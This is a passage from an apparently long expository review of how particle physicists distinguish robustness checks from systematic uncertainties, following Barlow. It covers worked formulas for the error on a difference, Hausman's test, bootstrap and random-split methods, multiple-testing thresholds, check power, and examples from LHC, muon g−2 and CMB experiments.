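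Often, though, the analyst has picked a simple function because it seemed to fit. Suppose a straight-line background gives 12.1 ± 0.5, and adding a quadratic term gives 12.3 ± 0.7. By Wilks' theorem, if the straight line is right and the sample is large, twice the rise in the log-likelihood from adding the term follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 4 only about one time in twenty. A value much larger than 4 means that the line is inadequate, and the analyst should then switch to the quadratic rather than average the two results.

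A small rise is harder to interpret. As Barlow notes, the comparison can show whether the extra term is worth adding, but both functions may still describe the data poorly. The quadratic fit has a larger error because it no longer assumes that the curvature is exactly zero. If there is good reason to believe in a straight line, the error remains ± 0.5 and the quadratic fit was a check. If the line was just the simplest thing to try, the analyst has fixed a nuisance parameter at zero without evidence, and ± 0.7 better reflects the uncertainty. Either way, the difference of 0.2 between the results does not go into the error.

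The hardest case is choosing between different kinds of function when no theory favours any of them. Barlow's 2020 example is a study of Higgs bosons decaying to two photons, carried out by the CMS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Different background models, such as polynomials and exponentials, give different results. Nobody knows the true form, so rerunning the analysis with each model is an uncertainty evaluation. The analyst could estimate the uncertainty from the scatter of the results, as in the formula for several models of equal standing.

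Barlow prefers to treat the choice of function as a nuisance parameter with discrete values, such as "polynomial" and "exponential". The analyst then profiles it by fitting every function at each value of the quantity of interest and keeping the highest likelihood. Suppose a polynomial gives 12.1 ± 0.5 and an exponential with the same number of parameters gives 12.5 ± 0.5, but the exponential's best log-likelihood is lower by 0.15. The combined interval ends where the higher of the two log-likelihood curves has dropped by 0.5 from the overall maximum. The lower limit is 11.6, the same as for the polynomial alone, but including the exponential raises the upper limit from 12.6 to 12.9.

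If the exponential's best log-likelihood were lower by more than one half, it would have no influence on the interval. The analyst therefore doesn't need to remove functions that fit badly. Functions with more parameters need a penalty, because extra parameters improve almost any fit. The method still depends on which functions are included, so the analyst should choose them before seeing how each one affects the result.

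### When the two answers conflict

Barlow presents the two questions as alternative ways to reach the same classification. Their answers can differ in either direction, and Barlow does not discuss what to do when that happens.

Analysts sometimes expect an effect without knowing how far to vary the input. For example, theorists calculate collision rates as a series and stop after a few terms. The incomplete answer depends on two somewhat arbitrary energies, called the renormalisation and factorisation scales, although the complete answer would not. Physicists usually halve and double these scales and count the change as an uncertainty, but the factor of two is a convention, not based on a measurement. Barlow says only that the nature of this uncertainty is "subtle". The variation is not a check, because the result would shift even if nobody had made a mistake. Swapping one uncertain model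 for another is similar.

Other changes have a definite size but are not expected to affect the result. LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, can reverse the polarity of its magnet so that positive particles bend the way negative ones did before. The corrected result should be the same with either polarity, so LHCb uses the comparison as a check.

A calibration error can work this way too. In one ATLAS analysis, the luminosity, which determines how many collisions of a given type to expect, was uncertain by 1.7 per cent. If an analyst takes the ratio of two rates from the same collisions, the luminosity cancels. Raising it by 1.7 per cent should then leave the ratio unchanged, and any change means the program has a bug.

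The first question is, in effect, whether a correct analysis could show a shift, and it gives the right classification in all of these cases. Barlow's 2002 paper describes checks in much the same way, as variations with a known correct outcome, "either absolutely or in relation to other results". The second question is more useful for deciding whether the analyst is ready to quote a number. An expected effect with no definite amount is an uncertainty of unknown size. To size it, the analyst needs a calibration or an expert's estimate, and without either may have to use a rough convention. BaBar's rule, which has only the first question, classifies these cases correctly.

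### Borderline choices at the Large Hadron Collider

Barlow's 2020 review describes twelve analyses, four each from ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, and shows that experienced physicists classify similar variations differently. Barlow apologises for describing the analyses as a non-expert, and they are examples rather than a random sample, so they don't show how common any practice is.

In a study of B_s meson decays, the ATLAS collaboration counted several changes of analysis method as sources of systematic uncertainty. It varied the binning used for the detector's angular acceptance and raised the order of the polynomials describing the background from 14 to 16. For events with more than one B_s candidate, it tried keeping the one with the highest transverse momentum (momentum perpendicular to the beam) instead of the one with the best fit.

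In its study of B⁰ mesons decaying to pairs of charmed mesons, LHCb treated some fairly similar changes as checks. One changed the knots of a spline, the points where the pieces of a flexible curve join. Others split the data by magnet polarity, by decay channel and by the algorithm that identified the meson's initial type. All the differences were within two standard deviations, so LHCb assigned no uncertainty to them. But in the same analysis LHCb assigned an uncertainty for the choice of mass model, and Barlow suspects that this uncertainty was too large.

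Barlow considers varying the binning fine as a check but "questionable" as an estimate of uncertainty. ATLAS had some reason to expect an effect, since coarse bins can distort an acceptance that changes with angle, but finer bins or a smooth curve would address the problem more directly. Adding two orders to the polynomial is also doubtful as an estimate of uncertainty, because the extra orders belong in the nominal analysis if they are a real improvement, and otherwise much of the shift may be chance.

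Changing the rule for choosing a candidate looks more like a check, because a correct efficiency should account for whichever rule the analyst uses. But ATLAS could reasonably worry that its simulation did not reproduce how often each rule picks the wrong candidate. In that case, the frequency of wrong choices is the uncertain input, and swapping the rules varies it indirectly. The effect was small, so it made little difference whether the rerun was treated as a check or as an uncertainty evaluation.

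Fit bias is a better test of the first question. Analysts look for it by simulating many experiments with a known true value, fitting each one, and comparing the average result with that value. Barlow advises thinking hard about whether to expect a bias. Some respectable estimators are biased in small samples, and the analyst should then measure the bias, correct for it, and include the correction's uncertainty. If the estimator should be unbiased, the same simulated fits are a check on the program.

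LHCb found no bias in the B⁰ analysis but still included the uncertainty on the average bias as a systematic uncertainty. Barlow calls this "cautious". The size of such a term depends heavily on computing time, even when the detector is the same. If individual fits scatter by 0.5, 100 simulated experiments determine the average bias to 0.05, and 10,000 determine it to 0.005.

Some analyses kept checks separate from uncertainty evaluations. For example, Barlow notes that ATLAS made many checks in its search for events with four top quarks and added none of them to the systematic error.

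### Uncertainty as a form of robustness

Some philosophers of science argue that checks and uncertainty evaluations have more in common than Barlow allows. In *Securing the Empirical Value of Measurement Results*, Staley (2016) describes the estimation of systematic uncertainty in particle physics as "a minimal form of quantitative robustness analysis". Staley explains the value of this estimation with a theory of secure evidence that dates back to *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004).

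Robustness analysis is a broader idea than a robustness check. The philosopher William Wimsatt described it as deriving or measuring something in a variety of independent ways, finding what stays the same, working out how far the agreement extends, and explaining where it breaks down. Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, show how systematic uncertainty fits this description by building up a measurement in stages:

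- The analyst feeds the data into a model of the measurement and gets a single number, say 12.1. Without some idea of how much a repeat measurement would differ, the number is no use for testing a theory.
- The analyst adds assumptions about random variation and gets 12.1 ± 0.3. This is better, but any conclusion still depends on the other assumptions in the model being correct.
- The analyst reruns the calculation with a family of variant models, each of which replaces at least one doubtful assumption with a plausible alternative. The result is now 12.1 ± 0.3 ± 0.4, and what stays the same is that every variant gives an answer within the stated range.

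The variants share the same data and nearly all the same assumptions, so they are hardly independent in the ordinary sense. Ritson and Staley accept that the variants' independence is minimal but argue that it is enough, because each variant contains an assumption that might be right if the corresponding assumption in the nominal model is wrong.

They use the argument to answer a worry about circular reasoning. Simulating proton collisions requires a parton distribution function, which describes how a proton's quarks and gluons share its momentum. Physicists then use the measured collision rates to test such functions, possibly including the one they assumed. Suppose function A predicts a rate of 12.0 and function B predicts 14.0, and the measured rate is 12.1 if the analyst assumes A and 12.2 if the analyst assumes B. With a total error of 0.5, the measurement favours A whichever function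 the analyst assumed. If assuming B had given 13.8, the systematic uncertainty would have been about 1.7, too large for the measurement to favour either function. An analyst who had assumed A could then not have used the result as evidence for A.

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, objects that judging whether methods are independent depends on uncertain background assumptions, and he doubts that there is a general way to identify the problematic ones. Ritson and Staley reply that physicists do identify them when they estimate uncertainties, with or without a general criterion. This is a good defence of the practice, but it does not show that the physicists' list of doubtful assumptions is complete. Checks are useful because they may reveal an assumption that nobody thought to vary, which an uncertainty evaluation cannot cover.

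This part of the argument therefore doesn't undermine Barlow's distinction. Even if every uncertainty evaluation is a robustness analysis, not every robustness check has to measure an uncertainty. Ritson and Staley say that the variants should reflect alternatives that are plausible or that someone could reasonably have chosen. A bug in the program is not a plausible alternative, so it doesn't belong in the error bar, and rerunning the analysis on half of the data doesn't introduce an alternative assumption.

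Another difference is that a check can fail. If the result shifts far enough, the analyst looks for a mistake. In an uncertainty evaluation, a shift of 4 just produces a larger error than a shift of 0.4, so the results agree partly because the analyst has enlarged the error to cover the variants. (Barlow's formula for two extreme models is an exception, because the error it gives is too small to reach either of them.)

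### Choices that a measurement leaves open

Later work by Staley and the physicist Pierre-Hugues Beauchemin poses a more difficult challenge. In *Making measurement useful* (2025), they ask how a result obtained with one procedure can be useful to people working in other conditions. In *How uncertainty and underdetermination allow measurement to produce useful results*, they base part of their answer on underdetermination, which here means that the aims and resources of a measurement do not settle exactly how to do it.

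Their example is measuring the diameter of an object with a caliper. The experimenter could correct for the temperature of the object, the temperature of the caliper's scale, the roughness of the contact and the play between the jaws. Each correction takes work, and reasonable people might include different ones and get slightly different diameters. A good uncertainty estimate covers these differences, so that somebody who would have made other choices can still use the result. But a wider interval makes it harder to separate competing theories. If the interval is x ± Δx, the measurement may not distinguish two theories whose predictions are less than 2Δx apart.

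This seems to conflict with Barlow's distinction. Bin widths, fit ranges and selection cuts are also choices that the procedure leaves open, so the shifts they cause might belong in the error too.

When changing a selection cut shifts the result, the shift usually should not be added to the uncertainty. An object's temperature is a fact about the world, so if two experimenters assume different temperatures, at least one of them is wrong, but two selection cuts can both be right. After the proper corrections they estimate the same quantity, and their answers differ because they use somewhat different events. The statistical error already allows for that kind of chance variation, so adding the shift would count some of it twice.

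Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, go further and include cross-checks in an "uncertainty inquiry", their term for any investigation of what might make a result vary. Their examples include two historical measurements of the speed of light. In 1728 James Bradley compared stars of different brightness and found the same speed from each. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau, who timed light with a rotating toothed wheel, varied the aperture, the distance to the mirror and the speed of the wheel, and reported consistent results without an error bar. Barlow would call most of these tests checks.

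Alfred Cornu repeated Fizeau's experiment with a target precision of 0.1 per cent and published the result in 1876. He argued that each source of error was small enough for the target, often without putting a number on it, and then quoted the target as the uncertainty, giving 300,400 ± 300 km/s. The modern value is 299,792 km/s, about two of Cornu's error bars away. That is not extraordinary for a one-standard-deviation error, but it shows the weakness of his method, which is that several errors can each be below a limit and still add up to more than the limit.

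Beauchemin and Staley are right that all three physicists were learning how reliable their results were, and that checks contribute to this. A check that finds no shift also limits how large an unsuspected effect could be, to roughly the precision of the check. The two activities therefore provide overlapping information, but the analyst still has to respond differently, by giving a range for an uncertain temperature and repairing a faulty wheel.

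How plausible an alternative must be to count as an uncertainty is a matter of degree. An energy scale that is uncertain by 1 per cent clearly qualifies, and an arbitrary bin width normally does not. A background function can lie anywhere between them. If theory strongly supports a straight line, trying a quadratic is a check. As that support weakens, the quadratic becomes a serious alternative, and there is no precise point at which it stops being a check. If analysts record their reason for choosing the line before they try anything else, readers can at least judge how serious an alternative the quadratic was.

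## How large a difference means that a check has failed?

A check rarely reproduces the nominal result exactly, even when nothing is wrong. The discrepancy, Δ, is the nominal result minus the result of the check. To judge whether Δ is too large, the analyst needs σΔ, the standard deviation Δ would have from chance alone.

In the 2002 paper, Barlow rejects the common shortcut of accepting any shift that is small compared with the statistical error, because analyses that share most of their data should agree much more closely than that.

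### The error on a difference

Suppose the nominal analysis gives a₁ ± σ₁ and the check gives a₂ ± σ₂. If chance moves the two results by e₁ and e₂, it moves Δ by e₁ − e₂. The average of (e₁ − e₂)² is the average of e₁², plus the average of e₂², minus twice the average of e₁e₂. The first two averages are σ₁² and σ₂². The last is the covariance, which equals ρσ₁σ₂, so

σΔ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

This is the formula for the difference between two results that share a systematic uncertainty, except that here the correlation ρ comes from shared data and is hard to find.

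It is easy to find when the check uses a subset of the data. Let the nominal result be the average of N_T measurements, each with a spread of σ, and let the check average N_S of them. Then σ₁ = σ/√N_T and σ₂ = σ/√N_S. Only N_S measurements appear in both averages, with a weight of 1/N_T in one and 1/N_S in the other. The covariance is therefore

N_S × (1/N_T) × (1/N_S) × σ² = σ²/N_T = σ₁²

This makes ρ equal to σ₁/σ₂, and the general formula becomes

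σΔ² = σ₂² − σ₁²

For example, suppose the error is 0.0100 on the whole sample and 0.0141 on half of it. Then σΔ is √(0.0141² − 0.0100²) = 0.0100, and a shift of 0.025 is a 2.5σ discrepancy. An analyst who treated the two results as independent would add the errors in quadrature, get 0.0173, and call the same shift 1.4σ. Comparing the two halves, which share no data, confirms the first answer. If one half is 0.025 above the result for the whole sample, the other is 0.025 below it. The halves differ by 0.050 with an error of 0.020, which is also 2.5σ.

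Comparing a shift with the statistical error can make it look less or more significant than it is. If the check uses 90 per cent of the data, σΔ is only 0.0033, so a shift of 0.0100, equal to the statistical error, is three times σΔ. If the check uses a tenth of the data, σΔ is 0.030, so a shift of twice the statistical error is smaller than σΔ and unremarkable.

Experiments on the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, use this formula routinely. They measure how fast the muon's spin turns in a magnetic field by counting particles from muon decays, since the count rises and falls as the spins turn. Disturbances soon after the muons enter the storage ring could bias the fit to these counts, so physicists repeat it with later and later starting times, dropping more early data each time. The *Final Report of the Muon E821 Anomalous Magnetic Moment Measurement at BNL*, from Brookhaven National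 Laboratory, plots these results inside a band of width √(σ₂² − σ₁²), which starts at zero and widens as the subset shrinks. In a later experiment at Fermilab, one fitted parameter seemed to vary with the starting time, but *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) reports that its largest deviation was only about 1.5σ, given the change in the amount of data.

Simple subtraction can fail if the events in the subset are more informative than average. In the Brookhaven experiment, the count of high-energy electrons rose and fell by a larger fraction, which physicists call a larger asymmetry. If the asymmetry is A₁ in the whole sample and A₂ in the subset, and the two oscillations are in step, the Brookhaven formula is

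σΔ² = σ₂² − σ₁²(2A₁/A₂ − 1)

With σ₁ = 1.0, σ₂ = 1.2 and A₁/A₂ = 0.9, the uncertainty on the difference, σΔ, is 0.80. Simply subtracting the variances gives 0.66, which makes every discrepancy look about a fifth more significant than it is. The subtraction fails because a fit that gives every electron the same weight does not make the best use of the whole sample.

### Two methods on the same data

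When the check uses a different method, there is usually no simple formula for ρ, but Barlow shows how to put limits on σΔ using the minimum variance bound, also called the Cramér–Rao bound. No unbiased estimate from a given set of data can have a variance below this bound, σ₀², and the analyst can calculate σ₀ from the likelihood.

Consider a weighted average of the two results, wa₁ + (1 − w)a₂. Choosing w to make its variance as small as possible gives

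σ_min² = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This average is itself an estimate from the same data, so σ_min² cannot be less than σ₀². The denominator is σΔ², and the general formula lets us replace ρ with an expression in σΔ. Let s₁² = σ₁² − σ₀² and s₂² = σ₂² − σ₀², the amounts by which the two variances exceed the bound. The condition σ_min² ≥ σ₀² then becomes

σΔ⁴ − 2(s₁² + s₂²)σΔ² + (s₁² − s₂²)² ≤ 0

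The left-hand side is a quadratic in σΔ², with roots (s₁ − s₂)² and (s₁ + s₂)². It is negative only between them, so

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ σΔ ≤ s₁ + s₂

If σ₀ = 1.0, σ₁ = 1.1 and σ₂ = 1.2, then s₁ is 0.46, s₂ is 0.66, and σΔ lies between about 0.21 and 1.12. The value for independent results, 1.63, is outside this range. A discrepancy of 0.15 is below 1σ anywhere in the range, and a discrepancy of 5 is above 4σ. But a discrepancy of 0.6 could be anything from 0.5σ to 2.9σ, so the limits do not always show whether the check has failed.

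An estimate that reaches the bound is called efficient. If the nominal analysis is efficient, s₁ is zero, the two limits are equal, and σΔ² is again σ₂² − σ₁². Barlow expects this in many cases, because the standard analysis is often the most efficient possible.

However, subtraction may be inaccurate even when the nominal analysis is nearly efficient. Suppose the nominal error is 2 per cent above the bound and the check's error is 5 per cent above it. If the bound is σ₀ = 1.0, subtraction gives σΔ = 0.25, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.52. A discrepancy that is 3σ by subtraction could therefore be only 1.4σ. A slight inefficiency matters more when the two errors are closer together.

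### Hausman's test in econometrics

Economists use the same subtraction. *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1976) proposed a general way to test an assumption behind a statistical model by comparing two estimates. One is efficient if the assumption is true but biased if it is false. The other is less precise but unbiased in both cases.

For example, suppose a survey follows the same people for several years. A "random effects" model assumes that each person's unmeasured traits are unrelated to the explanatory variables, which lets it use differences between people as well as changes over time. A "fixed effects" model uses only the changes within each person, so it is less precise but does not need the assumption. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the assumption is probably wrong. When Hausman applied the test to a model of this kind, it decisively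 rejected random effects.

Both estimates come from the same data, so finding the variance of their difference looks difficult. Hausman's solution is that an efficient estimate must be uncorrelated with its difference from any other unbiased estimate. If they were correlated, one could add a suitable fraction of the difference to the efficient estimate and reduce its variance, which is impossible because the variance is already at its minimum. The less precise estimate is therefore the efficient one plus an uncorrelated difference, so its variance is the sum of their variances. Rearranging gives

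variance of the difference = variance of the less precise estimate − variance of the efficient estimate

This is Barlow's σ₂² − σ₁². Hausman contrasts it with an earlier suggestion by the econometrician Denis Sargan, to check whether the efficient estimate falls outside the other estimate's confidence region. For errors of 1.0 and 1.2, Sargan's method compares the difference between the estimates with 1.2, and Hausman's compares it with 0.66. Sargan's method is close to the physicists' shortcut of comparing a shift with the statistical error, and it is too lenient for the same reason.

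Both versions of the rule hold only if one of the estimates is efficient, which in the subset case means that the average of the whole sample has to be the best estimate available. This condition often fails in economics. For example, ordinary least squares is not efficient if some data points scatter more than others. *The Hausman Test, and Some Alternatives, with Heteroskedastic Data* (2012) lists several remedies, the first of which is to estimate the variance of the difference directly.

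### Finding σΔ by resampling

A direct estimate is also the natural choice for a physicist who has no formula. The bootstrap is one way to get it:

1. Draw events at random from the real data, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Run both analyses on this new sample and record the difference between them.
3. Repeat many times, and take the standard deviation of the differences as σΔ.

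Both analyses must use the same resampled events each time, or the procedure loses the correlation it is supposed to measure. The differences will centre on roughly the observed Δ, not zero, so only their spread is useful here. If a realistic simulation is available, the analyst can instead simulate whole experiments, as in a test for fit bias, and run both analyses on each one.

Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, used the bootstrap to compare many analyses of the Fermilab muon data. They made 200 resampled versions of each major dataset, drawing blocks of about ten minutes of data instead of single events. (With 200 versions, chance makes σΔ itself uncertain by about 5 per cent.)

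The results of Aguillard and colleagues also allow a test of simple subtraction. One group analysed a dataset twice, first counting every decay particle above an energy threshold equally and then weighting each by its asymmetry. The unweighted method gave −98.833 ± 0.200 and the weighted one −98.729 ± 0.180, in parts per million relative to a reference frequency. Subtracting the squared uncertainties gives σΔ = √(0.200² − 0.180²) = 0.087, so the difference of 0.104 is 1.2σ. Treating the results as independent would have made it 0.4σ. Aguillard and colleagues report that subtraction agreed very well with the bootstrap for pairs of this kind, as it should, because asymmetry weighting makes nearly the best possible use of the data. When they divided the differences between all pairs of analyses by their expected sizes, the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.90, close to the expected 1.

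Astronomers who study the cosmic microwave background, the radiation that the Boomerang experiment mapped, often use random splits instead. They divide their observations into two halves, for example by whether the Sun was up, and subtract one map from the other. The sky is the same in both, so only noise should remain. In *Millimeter-Wavelength Constraints on Circular Polarization of the Cosmic Microwave Background* (2026), the team using the Simons Array, a group of telescopes in Chile, estimated how much noise to expect by assigning the observations to the two halves at random 200 times. They then counted the random splits that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If that count is n, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, called the p-value, is (n + 1)/201. It can't be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005, so a stricter threshold would need more random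 splits.

### Pass and fail zones

Once σΔ is known, Barlow's rule is that a check surely passes if the discrepancy is less than 1σ and surely fails if it is more than 4σ. If Δ follows a bell curve, chance alone produces a discrepancy above 1σ about one time in three and above 4σ about one time in 16,000. Between 1σ and 4σ, the decision depends on how many checks the analyst has made and how plausible a real difference would be. For example, Barlow says a physicist should more readily accept a difference in data taken in summer than in data taken on Tuesdays.

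Bayes' theorem shows roughly how much the initial plausibility of a shift matters. A discrepancy of 2.5σ can favour a real shift over chance by at most e^(2.5²/2), or about 23 to 1, and it reaches this maximum only for a real shift of exactly the observed size. If the analyst initially saw a one-in-five chance that the summer data were different, because the detector is sensitive to temperature, the discrepancy could raise this to about 85 per cent. If the initial probability for Tuesdays was one in a thousand, the same discrepancy could raise it only to about 2 per cent. At 4σ the maximum is about 3,000 to 1, which could raise even the Tuesday probability to 75 per cent.

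These initial probabilities are guesses, and an analyst who wants a check to pass can easily guess low. It is safer to write down, before running the check, whether a difference would be surprising. A low probability for Tuesdays also applies only to a real weekly effect, and a bug in the program that splits the data by date may have nothing to do with the day of the week.

### Many checks at once

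The more checks an analysis includes, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large discrepancy by chance. If discrepancies follow a bell curve, each has a 4.55 per cent probability of exceeding 2σ in either direction. With twenty independent checks and nothing wrong, the expected number beyond 2σ is 20 × 0.0455 = 0.9, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9545²⁰, or 61 per cent. A single 2σ discrepancy among twenty checks is therefore no reason for alarm, and finding none is unremarkable.

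Real checks usually share data, so they are not independent. The average number beyond 2σ is still 0.9, but large discrepancies tend to occur together, so the probability of at least one is typically below 61 per cent.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 per cent over twenty checks, each one should fail only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which corresponds to about 3σ. *Constraints on Inflationary Gravitational Waves with Two Years of SPT-3G Data* (2025) applies this rule and two others to the South Pole Telescope. The team split the data in five ways and compared the halves in three frequency bands and four combinations of signals, making 60 tests. It required that:

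- no single p-value should fall below 0.05/60, or 0.0008;
- all 60 together should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values are when nothing is wrong;
- the twelve p-values for each way of splitting, combined into one, should not fall below 0.05/5, or 0.01.

The data met all three conditions. The lowest single p-value, 0.023, came from the split by whether the Sun was up, but the twelve values for that split combined to give an ordinary 0.38. The second and third conditions are useful because the first would miss a problem that caused many modest discrepancies but no large one.

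A discrepancy can also be suspiciously small. *Improved Constraints on Cosmic Microwave Background Circular Polarization with CLASS* (2026) reports 48 such tests with another set of telescopes and counts a p-value as extreme if it is below 0.001 or above 0.999. Agreement much better than expected by chance usually means that the analyst has overestimated the noise. In that case σΔ is too large, and the other checks are too easy to pass.

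Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is too strict if the tests overlap heavily. The Simons Array team calculated four statistics for each split and wanted to use the lowest of the four p-values. If the four were independent, the lowest would fall below 0.05 by chance in 19 per cent of cases. The team therefore found the lowest p-value for every random split and compared the real split's lowest p-value with those, which allows for the overlap. However, the team also adjusted its data cuts until every test passed, so the final p-values no longer have their usual meaning.

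### Splitting the data into several parts

When the analyst divides the data into several non-overlapping parts, a single chi-squared test can replace separate comparisons. The test fits one constant to all k parts, so chi-squared should be close to k − 1 if nothing is wrong. For the two halves in the earlier example, it is 2 × (0.025/0.0141)² = 6.25, which is the square of 2.5, so the two methods agree. At Fermilab, muons arrived in a repeating sequence of eight bunches, and Aguillard and colleagues compared the results from each. Chance would produce a chi-squared at least as large as theirs 54 per cent of the time.

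The number of parts affects what the test can detect. Suppose the first half of a run really differs from the second by 2.5σ. With two parts, the p-value is 0.012. If the analyst splits the same data into ten parts, the difference still adds about 6.25 to chi-squared, but random scatter within the two halves adds about 8. The total is typically about 14.3, compared with the 9 expected if there were no real difference, and the p-value is 0.11. With a hundred parts, the p-value is about 0.34, which is too high to reveal the difference.

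Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2013), in *Measurement of the D*(2010)+ Natural Line Width*, split BaBar data into ten parts three separate times, by momentum, by reconstructed mass and by angle around the beam. If a chi-squared was larger than its number of degrees of freedom (here nine), they treated it as a sign of a systematic effect and added to the error accordingly. This is a very low threshold for a check because, as they point out, chance alone produces a larger value about half the time.

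Chi-squared also ignores the order of the parts. Ten results that rise steadily can have the same chi-squared as ten that jump about, although the steady rise is much more suspicious. In the BaBar analysis, a measured mass difference rose and fell smoothly with the angle around the beam. The physicists had seen the same pattern in other particles and expected it here, so they fitted a sine curve instead of a constant. They traced at least part of the variation to small errors in the map of the detector's magnetic field.

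### How a serious mistake can pass

A small Δ/σΔ may mean that the two analyses agree well, or only that σΔ is large. Discrepancies of 0.04 ± 0.20 and 0.4 ± 2.0 are both 0.2σ, but only the first rules out a shift of 1.0. The power of a check is the probability that it fails when a given mistake is present. Hausman warns that the test lacks power if the standard error is large compared with the estimated difference.

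To calculate it, suppose a mistake changes the expected value of Δ from zero to δ, and the check fails beyond z standard deviations. If Z is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

power = P(Z > z − δ/σΔ) + P(Z < −z − δ/σΔ)

Suppose the nominal result has a statistical error of 0.5, and a bug shifts it by 1.0. The shift is serious, because the quoted range of ± 0.5 would contain the true value only 16 per cent of the time instead of 68. If the bug does not affect the check, δ is 1.0.

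| σΔ | δ/σΔ | Power with a 2σ threshold | Power with a 3σ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.6% |

In the last row, a check with a 2σ threshold would miss the bug 93 per cent of the time. It would fail nearly as often without the bug (4.55 per cent of the time) as with it (7 per cent). The last column shows that raising the threshold to 3σ, to allow for twenty checks, makes each check much less likely to find a real mistake unless σΔ is small. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a mistake, δ has to be about 3.3σΔ with a 2σ threshold and 4.3σΔ with a 3σ one.

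*Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2024) uses this calculation to show how easily a test can miss a damaging error. The paper compares two methods of estimating how an economy responds to a shock, one more precise and the other less dependent on having the right model. Suppose the less precise method has a standard error 1.5 times as large, and a faulty model biases the more precise method by one of its own standard errors. The more precise method's nominal 95 per cent interval would then contain the truth only 83 per cent of the time, but Hausman's test at the 5 per cent level would detect the problem only about 15 per cent of the time.

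A small σΔ does not help detect a mistake that shifts both analyses equally, because δ is then zero. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (2022) proves the corresponding result for Hausman's test, which cannot detect a bias that the two estimators share. Hausman advises choosing a comparison in which the two estimates should differ substantially if the feared problem exists, while keeping the variance of the difference small.

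The analyst can sometimes reduce σΔ without collecting more data. For example, σΔ could be 2.0 if the analyst ran a slower, more careful program on about 6 per cent of the events and compared the answer with the nominal result for the whole sample. Nearly all of that σΔ comes from the small size of the subset. Running both programs on the same 6 per cent would be better. Each answer would have an error of about 2.06, but if their correlation were 0.99, σΔ would be only 0.29. If the bug shifts the subset by the same 1.0, the power with a 2σ threshold would rise from 7 to 92 per cent.

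## What should you do when a check passes?

When a check passes, Barlow advises analysts to "put a tick in the box and move on." The analyst records that the check passed and leaves the reported error unchanged, so a result of 12.1 ± 0.5 stays 12.1 ± 0.5.

Physicists often count the shifts from passed checks as systematic error, a practice that Barlow's 2002 paper caricatures. In his caricature, the analyst changes the selection cuts by arbitrary amounts until time or money runs out, adds all the shifts in quadrature, and calls the total a systematic error. If anyone objects, the analyst describes the total as "conservative".

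### Why the discrepancy stays out of the error

Barlow gives three reasons not to add the discrepancy to the error when a check passes. Adding it inflates the error. It is also inconsistent, because the analyst asked whether there was an effect, decided that there wasn't, and then allowed for one anyway. And it penalises diligence, because every extra check makes the error larger, so a less careful team gets a more impressive result.

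Suppose the statistical error is 1.0 and an analyst runs twelve checks, each with σΔ = 0.5, as for a check on 80 per cent of the data. If nothing is wrong, each discrepancy Δ is due to chance, and Δ² averages σΔ² = 0.25. Adding the twelve discrepancies in quadrature therefore adds 12 × 0.25 = 3 to the squared error on average, which is a spurious error of √3, or about 1.7. The total error rises from 1.0 to √(1 + 3) = 2.0. An analyst who ran no checks would get the same error from a quarter of the data. This inflation occurs even when the checks are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

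In the same example, running more checks puts a team at a disadvantage. A team that ran only three of the twelve checks would typically quote an error of 1.3 instead of 2.0. People combining results normally weight each by the inverse of its squared error, so the less thorough team's result would count for 2.3 times as much.

Barlow cites the experiments at LEP, CERN's former electron–positron collider, as evidence that inflation happens, because they seemed to agree with each other and with theory "far *too* well". If the results of four experiments scatter by 1.0 but each quotes an error of 2.0, the chi-squared for their agreement averages 0.75 instead of 3. One value that low is unremarkable, since chance gives 0.75 or less about 14 per cent of the time even with correct error estimates, but a long run of them would be suspicious. Barlow gives no figures for LEP, and the results could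 also agree too well if physicists stopped looking for mistakes once their answer matched everyone else's.

Inflated errors can also hide mistakes and discoveries. If a result differs from the theory by 4.0, an error of 1.0 makes this a 4σ disagreement that somebody has to explain. With an error of 2.0 it is only 2σ, and people may ignore it. Barlow warns physicists against using passed checks in this way, as "a shield behind which to hide thy dodgy result".

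### The "Barlow criterion"

Physicists who study collisions between heavy nuclei often use a rule they call the Barlow criterion or Barlow test, citing Barlow's 2002 paper. They change a cut or a setting, rerun the analysis, and divide the discrepancy by σΔ. If the ratio is above a threshold, often 1, they add the discrepancy in quadrature to the systematic uncertainty. Otherwise, they leave it out.

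Several examples come from ALICE, the experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that specialises in heavy nuclei. In *K0S- and (anti-)Λ-hadron correlations in pp collisions at √s = 13 TeV* (2021), the collaboration counted the particles that accompany a strange particle and used a threshold of 1σ for including a variation's shift in the errors. One variation reduced the number of bins for the collision's position from nine to seven, which added between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent to the errors on the strange-particle results. Another replaced a simple count of the entries in a peak with a fitted curve. Such changes of bin width and fit technique are normally checks. In the paper, a variation that "did not pass the test" is one whose shift was too small to include, which Barlow would call a pass.

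*Higher-order correlations between different moments of two flow amplitudes in Pb–Pb collisions* (2023) describes the same 1σ rule. One variation was to analyse the data from each polarity of ALICE's magnet separately, which changed the results by about 5 per cent, but LHCb treated the same comparison as a check. The polarity term probably made little difference to ALICE's total uncertainty, because using another detector to estimate how nearly head-on the collisions were changed the results by about 20 per cent.

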